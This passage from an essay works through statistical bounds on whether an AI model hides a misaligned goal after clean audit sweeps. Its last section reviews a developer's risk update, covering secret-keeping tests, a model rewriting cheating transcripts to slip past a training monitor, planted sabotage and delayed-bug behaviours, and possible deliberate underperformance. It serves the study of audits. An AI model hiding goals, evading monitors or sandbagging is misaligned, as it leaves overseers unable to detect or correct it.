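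Using the 95% lower bound on d from the same record, 0.37, gave a much higher probability of a hidden goal, 3.8%. That calculation treats a pessimistic d as the true value, whereas averaging weights each value of d by its probability. More tests would narrow the distribution. Beta(40, 10), which corresponds to roughly 40 finds and 10 misses, leaves a 0.06% chance of a hidden goal, close to the auditors' 0.04%.

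The choice of starting distribution matters when there are few tests. Another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), becomes Beta(3.5, 0.5) after three finds in three tries and gives 0.19% instead of 0.36%. The auditors can repeat the calculation with several distributions to see whether their conclusion holds. Every Beta distribution tried here gives a result under 1%, though none gives 0.04%.

The objection becomes more serious as the number of sweeps grows. The multiplier for one sweep depends only on the mean of d, and the multiplier for two depends only on the mean and variance, but a longer series depends increasingly on the lowest values of d. Under Beta(4, 1), d has a 6% chance of being below 0.5, yet those values contribute 64% of the multiplier for four sweeps. Over many sweeps, the multiplier depends on how much probability lies close to d = 0, where the method almost never finds the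 goal. Successful tests on easier goals give very little information about that part of the distribution. Auditors who cannot justify a particular shape for it can use a range of values for d, or calculate the worst case that fits the few facts they trust.

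## What follows if the detection probability is known only as a range?

Auditors who can't defend a single detection probability, or a distribution over it, may still be able to defend a range. If the auditors in the running example know only that d is between 0.2 and 0.8, then after four clean sweeps the probability of a hidden goal is between 0.04% and 9.3%. They reported 0.04%, the bottom of that range, but nothing they know favours it over the other values.

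Statisticians and philosophers call this approach imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the term back at least to Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). A set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs, and the encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one function. When new evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule separately, and the lowest and highest results give the new range.

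The members of the set have no weights, not even equal ones. The encyclopedia's example is an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a blue marble is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Treating every proportion as equally likely would make it exactly 1/3, which is more precise than anyone's knowledge of the urn supports. In the audit, treating every d from 0.2 to 0.8 as equally likely would give a 2.7% chance of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps, but the range alone gives no reason to pick that figure.

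### Two calculations are enough

The audit's committee has a member for every value of d from 0.2 to 0.8, and they all start from the 20% prior. The posterior falls steadily as d rises, so the extreme answers come from the two ends of the range:

- at d = 0.8, the odds are 0.25 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0004, or a probability of 0.04%
- at d = 0.2, the odds are 0.25 × 0.8⁴ = 0.1024, or a probability of 9.3%.

The probability that the model has no hidden goal is therefore between 90.7% and 99.96%.

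The auditors can also use a range for the prior. The posterior rises with the prior, so the highest posterior comes from the highest prior and the lowest detection probability. With a prior between 5% and 30%, the probability of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps is between 0.008% and 14.9%.

Walley distinguished between a probability that has a correct but unknown value and one that has no definite value. The detection probability seems to have a correct value, since a given method succeeds at some rate on a given goal whether or not anybody has measured it. The prior probability of a hidden goal may have no definite value. The calculation is the same in both cases, but only the range for a correct but unknown value will shrink to a point if researchers keep measuring.

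A range also removes two assumptions behind the 0.04%. The auditors no longer need d to be the same in every sweep, because the extreme cases are still those in which every sweep is at the lower end of the range or every sweep is at the upper end. They don't need the sweeps to be independent either, if the range covers each sweep's chance of finding a goal that all the earlier sweeps have missed. The chance that four sweeps all miss is then the product of the four chances of a miss. But this condition makes the lower end harder to defend, because an auditor might accept that a first sweep has at least a 0.2 chance of finding a goal and still doubt that a fourth does after three misses.

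### When the range is too wide to learn anything

If the detection probability d is at least 0.2, each additional clean sweep lowers the upper bound on the probability of a hidden goal. From a prior of 20%, the bound falls to 4.0% after eight clean sweeps and below 1% after fifteen. If d could be 0, the bound stays at 20% however many sweeps come back clean, because a method that never detects hidden goals would return clean sweeps whether or not the model had one.

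The result is worse if the auditors don't commit to a prior. Suppose they know that d is exactly 0.8 but allow any prior strictly between 0 and 1. The prior odds of a hidden goal can then be any positive number. Four clean sweeps multiply those odds by 0.0016, which can still give any positive number, so the posterior can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, as the prior could. For example, a committee member who started out 99.998% sure of a hidden goal would still be about 99% sure after the four sweeps.

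Philosophers call this inertia. The usual argument for imprecise probability is that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. As Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, this seems to mean that the set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma: a person with such a set can't learn from new evidence, and the ways of avoiding this seem to go beyond the evidence. The auditors can avoid inertia by ruling out extreme priors. If they cap the prior at 95%, the upper bound after four clean sweeps at d = 0.8 drops to 3.0%. The audit results can't justify that cap, so the auditors have to argue for it on other grounds.

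### When the range gets wider

So far there have been no false alarms. Now suppose that the prior is 20% again, d is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the false-alarm rate f could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Each clean sweep multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is largest when d is lowest and f is highest. The upper bound on the odds is

0.25 × (0.8/0.7)⁴ = 0.43,

which is a probability of 29.9%. The lower bound is still 0.04%. The auditors started with a probability of exactly 20%, and after four results that sound reassuring they can no longer rule out 29%. Four more clean sweeps would raise the upper bound to 42%.

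This happens because the auditors have allowed for the possibility that the false-alarm probability, f, is larger than the detection probability, d. If it is, a clean sweep is evidence for a hidden goal, so the committee members disagree about whether a clean sweep is evidence for or against one. A sweep that reports a goal doesn't settle the matter either, because it multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by d/f, which could be as low as 0.2/0.3 or, if there are never any false alarms, infinite.

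| Result of one sweep | Lowest probability of a hidden goal | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No sweep yet | 20% | 20% |
| Clean | 4.8% | 22.2% |
| Goal reported | 14.3% | 100% |

Both possible results leave a range with 20% inside it. This is an example of dilation, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* as a uniform loss of precision. They point out that it conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, that it is worth getting free information before making a final decision. In 1993 they had studied which sets of probabilities are prone to dilation.

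Suppose a developer will release a model only if the highest probability of a hidden goal is below 25%. Before the audit, that figure is 20%, so the developer can release the model. After four clean sweeps it rises to 29.9%, and after any report it rises to 100%, because f might be zero. The developer knows in advance that the audit will block the release whatever the result, so it has a reason not to run the audit.

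That would be a bad reason to skip an audit, and no single committee member would agree with it. For any particular d and f, the average posterior over all possible results is 20%, and an auditor who knew those values could only gain from free sweeps. The problem arises because the rule uses only the committee's highest posterior and ignores which d and f produced it. According to the encyclopedia, the lowest and highest values leave out information that the full set contains. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows a rational person to become less opinionated as evidence comes in, so dilation is not merely an artefact of imprecise probability.

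If the auditors know that d is at least as large as f, a clean sweep can't raise the odds of a hidden goal, so the upper bound can't exceed the 20% prior, even if they don't know either rate. But they can't yet say that the audit has lowered the probability, because d and f might be equal, and the range is still 0.04% to 20%. To get the upper bound below the prior, they need to know that d exceeds f by some margin. If d is at least twice f, for example, the upper bound is 13.5%.

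### What a negative antibody test shows

Doctors face the same calculation when a patient's test comes back negative. The detection probability, d, corresponds to the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f, where f is the false-positive rate, corresponds to its specificity. The probability that a model has no hidden goal after one search finds nothing corresponds to the test's negative predictive value, which is the chance that someone who tests negative does not have the disease.

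*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) explains why the inputs are so uncertain. Researchers often can't observe who has been ill, except in special groups. They measure sensitivity in those groups and assume that it applies to everyone else, much as an auditor might measure d on planted goals. Calculating the predictive value also requires the share of the population that has been infected, which corresponds to the prior. For COVID-19 antibody tests, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration assumed that this share was 5%, while admitting that it didn't know.

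In *Bounding the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests, With Application to COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2020), Manski let the share vary over a range instead. For the tests the agency had authorised, his bounds on the probability that a result is correct were narrow for negative results and wide for positive ones. He kept sensitivity and specificity fixed in these calculations, but questioned whether it was realistic to assume they were known. His method also works with ranges for both, and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) develops it for cases where the reference test, which is used to establish who is ill, makes mistakes. The 2022 paper also notes that a test may be more sensitive in patients with severe symptoms than in those with mild ones. Audits may similarly be more sensitive to planted goals than to goals that were not planted.

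*Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives results for a range of values of all three inputs: sensitivity of at least 80%, specificity of at least 90%, and between 1% and 30% of people having antibodies. Across these ranges, the negative predictive value is at least 91.3%, so at most 8.7% of people who test negative have antibodies. A positive result is much less informative, because the chance that someone who tests positive has antibodies could be anywhere from 7.5% to 100%.

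The negative result is reassuring despite the vague inputs only because sensitivity is known to be at least 80%. If sensitivity could be as low as 20%, up to 28% of people who test negative might have antibodies, barely below the 30% at the top of the prior range. If it could be zero, the figure would be 32%, because people without antibodies would test positive more often than people with them, so a negative result would slightly raise the probability of antibodies. Auditors whose lower bound on d is 0.2 are in the same position as a doctor whose test may have a sensitivity of only 20%.

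### When an audit does find something

An unknown detection rate also limits what auditors can conclude from the problems they find. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* models a system's alignment as the share of its failures that developers have found and corrected. Suppose developers have corrected 90 failures and an audit finds eight more. If none of the eight is a false alarm, alignment is at most 90/98, or 92%, because any failures the audit missed would lower the true figure.

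If the developers know that the audit finds each hidden failure with probability 0.8, eight finds suggest about ten hidden failures, so they can correct the figure to 90/100, or 90%. This is an estimate, not a bound, because the audit may have been lucky or unlucky. If they know only that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, the estimates range from 69% to 90%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* proves that the raw figure is still an upper bound when they know nothing about the probability, but there is then no corresponding lower bound.

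Someone who wants to release the system needs a lower bound on the probability that it is aligned. An upper bound, such as a proof that this probability is at most 92%, can only justify holding the system back. When the audit finds nothing, the upper bound is 100%, so it can't justify holding the system back either.

The paper recommends measuring the detection rate on planted failures and reporting alignment with and without the correction. It warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. If they are, the corrected figure will be too optimistic.

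### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

One could object that the auditors have replaced one made-up number with two. The encyclopedia asks why a person's degree of belief in a claim about the climate should be 0.75 and not 0.75001, and one could also ask why d should be at least 0.2 and not 0.19. A range may look more careful than it is. If the true d is 0.1, the correct posterior is 14.1%, which is outside the auditors' posterior range of 0.04% to 9.3%.

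Auditors who claim that a model has no hidden goal need to defend only the lower end of their range for the detection probability d, because that end sets the largest posterior probability of a hidden goal. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that posterior from 9.3% to 14.1%. Raising the upper end from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the smallest posterior from 0.04% to 0.0025%, too small a change to matter to anyone worried about a hidden goal.

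The claim that the detection probability is at least 0.2 is weaker than the claim that it is exactly 0.8, so good evidence for the second is also good evidence for the first. The lower bound still needs evidence, such as a record of tests on planted goals, and a real goal may be harder to find than a planted one. That doubt applies at least as much to a single value.

Nor do the auditors have to choose an endpoint before they calculate. They can work backwards from the claim they want to make and ask which values of d they would have to rule out:

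| What else the auditors allow for | Lower end of d needed for "under 1%" |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the prior is 20% and there are no false alarms | 0.55 |
| A prior of up to 30% | 0.61 |
| A false-alarm rate of up to 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.73 |

The first line gives the break-even value of d for four clean sweeps. The other lines show how quickly that value rises when the auditors are also unsure of other inputs. A critic can then argue about whether d might be below 0.55, which is more useful than arguing about whether it is really 0.8.

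Supporters of imprecise probability hold that even someone with unlimited powers of reasoning and introspection may lack a precise belief when the evidence is poor. A defender of precise probabilities might reply that a sufficiently thoughtful auditor would have a single value for d, and that a range just reflects a failure to think hard enough. The supporters of imprecise probability seem right about an audit whose only direct evidence is four clean sweeps, because the auditors have too few misses to count and can't get more by thinking harder.

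### Can a wide range decide anything?

A range of 0.04% to 9.3% can be enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model, depending on how low the probability has to be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes two questions about such a range. The first is how robust the conclusion is to ignorance about the inputs, which is measured by the gap between the two ends. The second is whether the worst value is still acceptable, and a conservative assessor asks only this one. The gap here is large, at about nine percentage points, but it doesn't matter to a developer who needs a probability below 10%, because even the worst value meets that requirement.

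Suppose releasing a model with a hidden goal would cause 100 units of harm and holding back any model would cause 10. The expected harm from release is then between 0.04 and 9.3 units, so release is the better choice for every d in the range. Decision theorists call holding back a dominated option, and Manski recommends eliminating such options first.

If holding back carries a loss of only 1, the better option depends on the detection probability d. Manski describes two rules for choosing. Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the option with the best worst case. This is holding back, because its loss is 1, whereas the loss from release could be 9.3. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer compares each option with the best choice for the true d and picks the one with the smaller maximum excess loss. Release could be worse than the best choice by 8.3 and holding back by at most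 0.96, so the developer would again hold back. A developer who believed the single figure of 0.04% would have released the model.

The two rules can disagree. If the loss from holding back is 5, maximin still favours holding back, but minimax regret now favours release, which has a maximum regret of 4.3 against 4.96. There is no neutral way to choose between the rules, and Manski claims only that each is reasonable. So a range doesn't always settle whether to release the model, but it shows when the decision depends on something the auditors don't know.

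Wide ranges can also rule things out. Manski and Francesca Molinari calculated the share of people in Illinois who had been infected with COVID-19 by 24 April 2020, using bounds on the accuracy of swab tests and on the infection rate among untested people. They could only narrow the share to between 0.4% and 52.5%, but in the same analysis they put the proportion of infected people who had died at no more than 3.3%.

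A more serious drawback is that a range can't show how unlikely auditors think a value is. They may think d is very probably above 0.55 but be unable to rule out zero. Including zero returns the upper bound to 20%, as though they had never run the sweeps, but if they leave it out, they are claiming to know that the method works.

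## What is the worst case when only a few facts about the detection probability are trusted?

A range for the detection probability, d, either includes zero or rules it out, so it can't express the view that a useless method is unlikely but possible. Auditors who hold that view can instead state how much belief they give to low values of d, leave open how that belief is spread, and report the highest posterior that any distribution consistent with their statement can produce. In the running example, if auditors put 95% of their belief on a d of 0.8 and leave the other 5% open, the chance of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps is at most 1.27%. That is about 32 times the 0.04% they reported, but far below the 20% they would get from a range that includes zero.

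Finding this worst case is a form of robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst fixes what the evidence can justify, varies everything else, and looks for the most extreme posteriors.

### Doubts about the prior and doubts about the likelihood

An early version is *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRobertis and Hartigan, 1981), which puts lower and upper limits on the prior and shows that Bayes' rule turns them into similar limits on the posterior. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes Berger's demanding standard that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable sampling model would give roughly the same one. The sampling model, or likelihood, gives the probability of the observations under each hypothesis.

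Most of the research that followed varied the prior and kept the likelihood fixed. Pericchi's *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (1998) explains that the prior is, or seems to be, the weakest part of a Bayesian argument. Errors in the sampling model typically matter more, but statisticians can usually deal with them by testing rival models against the data.

That remedy doesn't work for an audit, because the detection probability is part of the likelihood and clean sweeps give the auditors almost no information about it. More clean sweeps won't help much. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood.

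Lavine's *Sensitivity in Bayesian Statistics* (1991) addressed the likelihood. Jewson calls it the most extensive analysis of its kind and says such formal analyses are rare. Basu's *Posterior Sensitivity to the Sampling Distribution* later let the prior and the sampling distribution vary together. Robustness was a keyword of Bayesian statistics in the 1980s, but according to *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, research on it then dwindled somewhat.

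Lavine put a prior over all the sampling models under consideration, which turns doubt about the likelihood into doubt about a prior. The auditors do the same when they treat the detection probability d as an unknown with its own distribution. Their posterior odds of a hidden goal are the prior odds times E[(1 − d)^n], the average chance that n sweeps all miss a goal that is there. The worst case is the largest value this average can take given the facts they trust about d.

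### Three things the auditors might trust

A contamination model keeps the auditors' stated distribution but allows for its being wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write it as

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the stated distribution, q is the contamination, and ε is the amount of error that the analyst considers possible. Here π₀ puts all its weight on d = 0.8, ε is 5%, and q can be any distribution at all. It does most harm at d = 0, where every sweep misses. The multiplier for four sweeps is then

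0.95 × 0.2⁴ + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0515,

which gives odds of 0.0129, or a probability of 1.27%.

The contaminating 5% supplies 97% of that multiplier, so the rest of the distribution barely affects the bound. Even unlimited clean sweeps could not bring the bound below 1.23%. To claim "under 1%" after four clean sweeps, the auditors would have to reduce ε to about 3.9%. The team that searched for Air France 447 used an extreme version of this model for its surface search, giving a weight of 0.7 to the possibility that the search had been ineffective.

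So far the auditors have doubted only d and kept the prior at exactly 20%. If 5% of their whole belief may be wrong, including their belief about whether there is a goal, the worst case puts all of that 5% on a goal that is present and that no sweep can find. The bound then rises to 6.2%.

Some auditors will distrust the figure of 0.8 altogether but still be 90% confident that d is at least 0.6. The worst distribution that fits this statement puts 90% of the belief at exactly 0.6 and 10% at zero. Its multiplier is 0.9 × 0.4⁴ + 0.1, or 0.123, which makes the chance of a hidden goal 2.98%. Pericchi considers it natural to ask people for statements of this form, but warns that they allow "very wild priors".

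Often the only figure available is an average success rate. Suppose the auditors trust that the mean of d is 0.8 and nothing more. Since 1 − d lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power cannot make it larger, so (1 − d)^n ≤ 1 − d. Averaging both sides gives

E[(1 − d)^n] ≤ 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The odds are therefore at most 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, a probability of 4.76%. No smaller bound is possible, because the odds are exactly 0.05 if there is an 80% chance that the method always finds this goal and a 20% chance that it never does. The first clean sweep then rules out the possibility that the goal exists and the method always finds it, so later clean sweeps leave the odds at 0.05.

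| What the auditors trust | Worst distribution of d | One clean sweep | Four | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d is 0.8 | all at 0.8 | 4.76% | 0.04% | 0% |
| d is 0.8, with 5% contamination | 95% at 0.8, 5% at 0 | 5.66% | 1.27% | 1.23% |
| 90% confidence that d is at least 0.6 | 90% at 0.6, 10% at 0 | 10.3% | 2.98% | 2.44% |
| The mean of d is 0.8 | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 4.76% | 4.76% | 4.76% |

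Trusting only the mean does not raise the bound after one sweep, because the calculation then uses only the mean, but after four sweeps it gives the highest of these bounds.

The best tool in *AuditBench* has an average success rate of 58%. If every goal were equally easy to find, four sweeps that found nothing would leave a 0.77% chance of a hidden goal. The average alone guarantees only that the chance is at most 9.5%. Goals are not all equally easy to find, since the tool did far better on document-trained models than on transcript-trained ones. If the rate varied only between those groups, and a real goal were equally likely to resemble any of the four kinds of model, the chance would be 2.8%. Variation within the groups would push it higher.

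Knowing how much d varies from goal to goal lowers the worst-case bound. Suppose the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.027, as for the Beta(4, 1) distribution. The worst distribution then puts 4% of the belief at d = 0 and 96% at d = 0.83, and the bound after four clean sweeps falls from 4.76% to 1.01%. Researchers could estimate the variance by running the same auditor twice on each planted goal and counting how often both runs miss, since that frequency estimates the average of (1 − d)².

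### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have taken the same kind of reasoning further. One of their standard cases is a nuclear power station's protection system, which acts only when something has gone wrong. They want to show that its probability of failing on any one demand is below a very low target, such as the 1 in 10,000 used at Sizewell B in the United Kingdom. The system typically has to pass a long series of tests without a failure.

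According to Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference for such assessments in 2011. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as 75% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The method then finds which prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable posterior. Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao, Salako and others have since applied it to software that may contain no faults, new systems that replace old ones, and self-driving cars.

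A clean sweep corresponds to a passed test, and a model with no hidden goal corresponds to software with no faults. The comparison no longer holds when failures are very rare. Software testers try to draw test cases with the same frequencies as in real operation, so a fault that almost never appears in tests should almost never matter in use. In an audit, however, a goal that no sweep can find may still affect what the model does after release, so d = 0 is the auditors' worst case.

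Salako and Muhammad state the general problem as follows. Let x be the unknown failure probability, and let g(x) be the likelihood of the test results. Let f(x) be that likelihood multiplied by the probability of whatever the assessor wants to claim, such as that the next m demands will succeed. The assessor divides the possible values of x into intervals and gives each interval a probability. The worst posterior is the smallest value of

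E[f(x)] / E[g(x)]

over all the priors that agree with those probabilities.

Infinitely many priors fit, but the assessor needs to consider only those that put all the belief in each interval at a single point. If a prior that fits has ratio φ, the average of f − φg under it is zero. A continuous function equals its average over an interval at some point of that interval, so the assessor can move all the belief in each interval to such a point. The overall average stays zero, so the ratio is still φ. These priors can therefore produce every posterior that the others can, including the worst. The auditors' 90% confidence that d is at least 0.6 gives two intervals, and the worst distribution has two points.

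Earlier papers solved problems of this kind one at a time, by methods that could look unrelated. Salako and Muhammad give one explicit solution, for any number of intervals and any record of passed and failed tests, for the claim that the software will succeed on future demands. When no test has failed, an intermediate value of x is the most damaging, because software with a very small x would probably succeed in future too, and software with a large x would probably have failed already. The worst prior therefore places the belief in each interval as close as possible to one critical value, which depends on the number of tests passed and the number of future demands.

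The same paper shows that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the assessor specifies the prior in finer detail, as it does in this audit. If the auditors accept only the probabilities that Beta(4, 1) gives for d being above or below 0.5, the chance of a hidden goal after four clean sweeps is at most 2.9%. If they accept its probabilities for four equal intervals, the bound falls to 1.0%, and for ten it falls to 0.54%. If they accept the whole distribution, the chance is 0.36%.

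An assessor who trusts less of a prior can need far more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor trusts a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, the software must pass 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor trusts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals of failure probability, the software must pass 46,861.

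A conclusion can be robust, meaning that its extreme values are close together, and still be unacceptable to a conservative assessor, who judges it by its worst value. With 5% contamination, the audit's posterior lies in a narrow range, from 0.04% to 1.27%, but a developer who requires it to be under 1% in the worst case must still reject the model.

### When passing more tests lowers confidence

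The calculations for software usually assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop that assumption and find that a long run of passed tests can eventually reduce an assessor's worst-case confidence.

Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The table compares worst-case confidence in that claim when the assessor is certain the tests are independent and when the assessor allows a 5% chance that they are positively correlated, so that successes cluster together.

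| Tests passed without failure | Tests certainly independent | 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If test results are perfectly correlated, software that passes one test passes them all. Software that narrowly misses the target would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. But good software with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has almost no chance of passing a million independent tests. After a million passes, the more likely explanation is that something is wrong with the tests. They may all have been easy, or the procedure for checking the results may be missing failures.

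If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing in this way, because fault-free software would also pass everything. The audit has the same protection as long as there are no false alarms, and the 1.23% floor under 5% contamination is an example.

False alarms remove that protection. Suppose each sweep independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm on an innocent model, and the 5% contamination stays at d = 0. The bound on the probability of a hidden goal falls to 1.9% after four clean sweeps, then rises to 9.3% after twenty and passes the original 20% after twenty-nine. The bound rises because an innocent model would seldom produce so many clean sweeps in a row, while a model with an undetectable goal always would. Auditors who see an implausibly clean record should therefore check whether their method is still working.

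### Worst cases that nobody believes

The assessor believes only the few stated constraints, and the worst prior shows what those constraints fail to exclude. Salako and Muhammad argue that this prior does not describe the assessor's beliefs, so a conclusion can rest on it even though no auditor thinks that d is either exactly 0.6 or exactly zero.

Auditors who find the worst distribution absurd can add their reason as a further constraint. Sivaganesan and Berger did this for contamination models by allowing only contaminations with a single peak. If the auditors require the contaminating 5% to have its peak at 0.8, the worst distribution spreads that 5% evenly between 0 and 0.8. The bound after four clean sweeps then falls from 1.27% to 0.35%.

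But this constraint needs evidence too, and the evidence from planted goals is against it. The *AuditBench* agent finds some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. A distribution with some belief near one and some near zero describes these results fairly well. For audits, the mean-only worst case therefore exaggerates a pattern that researchers have observed.

A related criticism is that worst-case priors often fit the data badly. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, study very large classes of priors. They concede that the worst ones "look nasty" and make the observed data very improbable, but maintain that they are not isolated pathologies. The audit's worst cases don't have this weakness. Four clean sweeps have a probability of 80% if d is certainly 0.8 and 84% under the worst distribution with the same mean, so the auditors can't dismiss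 that distribution as a poor fit.

### A different worst case for every claim

The worst prior also depends on the claim, which can look like cheating. Suppose the auditors trust their 20% prior but know nothing about the detection probability d. If the claim is that there is no hidden goal, the worst value of d is zero, and the probability of a goal stays at 20% after four clean sweeps. But a d of zero is the best case for the claim that the next four sweeps will also be clean, since they would certainly find nothing. The worst value for that claim is about 0.17, which gives a 5.6% chance that at least one of those sweeps detects a goal.

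Salako and Muhammad accept that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, given particular observations and beliefs. Their testing figures show this. With the uniform prior, 4,602 passed tests justify a 99% probability of surviving 46 more demands, a 90% probability of surviving 500 and an 82% probability of surviving 1,000. The conservative calculation requires 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 passed tests, respectively, for the same three claims.

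Each bound is still valid for its own claim, but it would be a mistake to combine them. For instance, a developer told to expect both a 20% chance of a hidden goal and a 5.6% chance that four more sweeps will report one would be misinformed, because no single value of d gives both figures. An assessor who needs a guarantee about several claims together has to find the worst case for the combination, which Salako and Muhammad leave to future work.

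### Does worst-case reasoning lead to paralysis?

If auditors trust very few facts about the detection probability, audits that find nothing may not reassure them at all. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar case in software testing. If software has failed even one test and the assessor's beliefs divide the failure probability into only two intervals, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, no matter how many tests the software has passed.

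They expect readers to call this too conservative and think that objection is misguided, because the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. That is a good defence of the bound as a summary of the evidence, but a weaker defence of acting on it, because a developer who refused every model with a poor worst case might hold back many harmless ones.

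Some of this may be unavoidable. Owhadi and Scovel suggest that learning and robustness conflict to some degree, and in one of their examples, a constraint strong enough to make the method robust also makes learning impossible. Similarly, the less the auditors assume about d, the more secure their bound is, but the less each further sweep can lower it.

Auditors can still use the bound to see which assumption would help most. If they are 90% confident that d is at least 0.6, the bound is 2.98% after four clean sweeps and 2.45% after eight, so the extra four lower it only slightly. If they could also establish that d is never below 0.2, the bounds would be 1.57% and 0.43%, and further sweeps would keep lowering them. To establish that minimum, they would need tests on the goals that are hardest to find.

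## How should an audit state its confidence?

In April 2026 Anthropic had to make a claim much like the one in the running example about a real model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at hacking that the company offered it only to a limited group of partner organisations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model concludes "with moderate confidence" that it has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk from misalignment. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, so the claim covers both hidden goals and bad habits that serve no goal.

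The argument follows Bayes' rule, with words in place of numbers. Anthropic starts from a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that influence most of what a model does. Its assessment then found no sign of any. Anthropic sees three possible explanations: the model has no unknown propensity of this kind, it has one and concealed it, or it has one that the tests did not bring out often or clearly enough. Anthropic considers it significantly more likely that the model has no such propensity, but how much more likely depends on the detection probability, d.

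### Evidence about d, but no value

To show that concealment was unlikely, Anthropic tested whether the model could keep a secret. One test required the model to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. When it also wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, whereas earlier models almost never did. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could protect it reliably. These results imply a high d for a coherent goal, because the model would have to keep that goal secret throughout the assessment. But the secret was in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal that exists only in the weights. Anthropic also can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose.

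Anthropic relies mainly on observing its own staff use the model for real work to show that its tests would have revealed a bad propensity. It accepts that no assessment can cover every situation, and it expects narrow behaviours, such as a backdoor planted in the training data, to be especially hard to catch.

The update does give detection rates for monitors, the AI systems that check a model's work. One monitor flagged 72% of synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. Another almost never caught the best attack by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A third, which watches training, caught about 90% of the known forms of cheating that Anthropic tried on it. When Mythos Preview could read this monitor's reasoning and rewrite the cheating transcripts up to 50 times, the monitor rated about 40% of those forms below the threshold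 for a severe issue. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard.

These figures give the chance of flagging bad behaviour when it occurs. An audit's d also depends on whether the behaviour occurs during the audit, and the update includes no figure for that. The closest evidence is the record of Anthropic's auditing games.

| What the auditors had to find | Result |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model trained to exploit errors in reward models | Human investigators found it |
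| Ten quirks that instructions gave to Claude Sonnet 3.5 models | An automated audit found 7 |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models with subtle misalignment from realistic training | The automated audit rated all 4 as less aligned than comparison models |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic | A human with an auditing agent found all 3 and flagged neither of 2 innocent models |
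| A model that inserts bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

Anthropic writes that auditing succeeded in every exercise before the last. This includes the ten-quirk game, although the audit missed three of the quirks, including a passive form of research sabotage relevant to the risks in the update. In the game with four misaligned models, a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also milder problems in all four comparison models. The number of exercises is also unclear, since the text mentions four and the update describes five.

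Counting the first game as one find, the audits found 15 of 19 planted behaviours, or 79%, close to the 0.8 in the running example. The 95% lower bound on d would be 0.58. From a 20% prior, a single clean audit would leave a 5.0% chance of a hidden goal at the observed rate and 9.5% at the lower bound.

But the 19 tries should not really be combined into one total, because the models, auditors and methods all differed. The last game matters most for rare behaviours. Anthropic chose a behaviour that would be difficult to find by auditing, and it takes the miss as consistent with its view that an assessment may overlook what seldom or never happens in tests and pilot use. One try with no finds supports no lower bound above zero on d for behaviours of that kind. Anthropic adds that its monitors do detect the bugs once the model starts inserting them, and that current internal use would not trigger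 the behaviour. Both points make harm less likely without raising the audit's d.

### Two known misses

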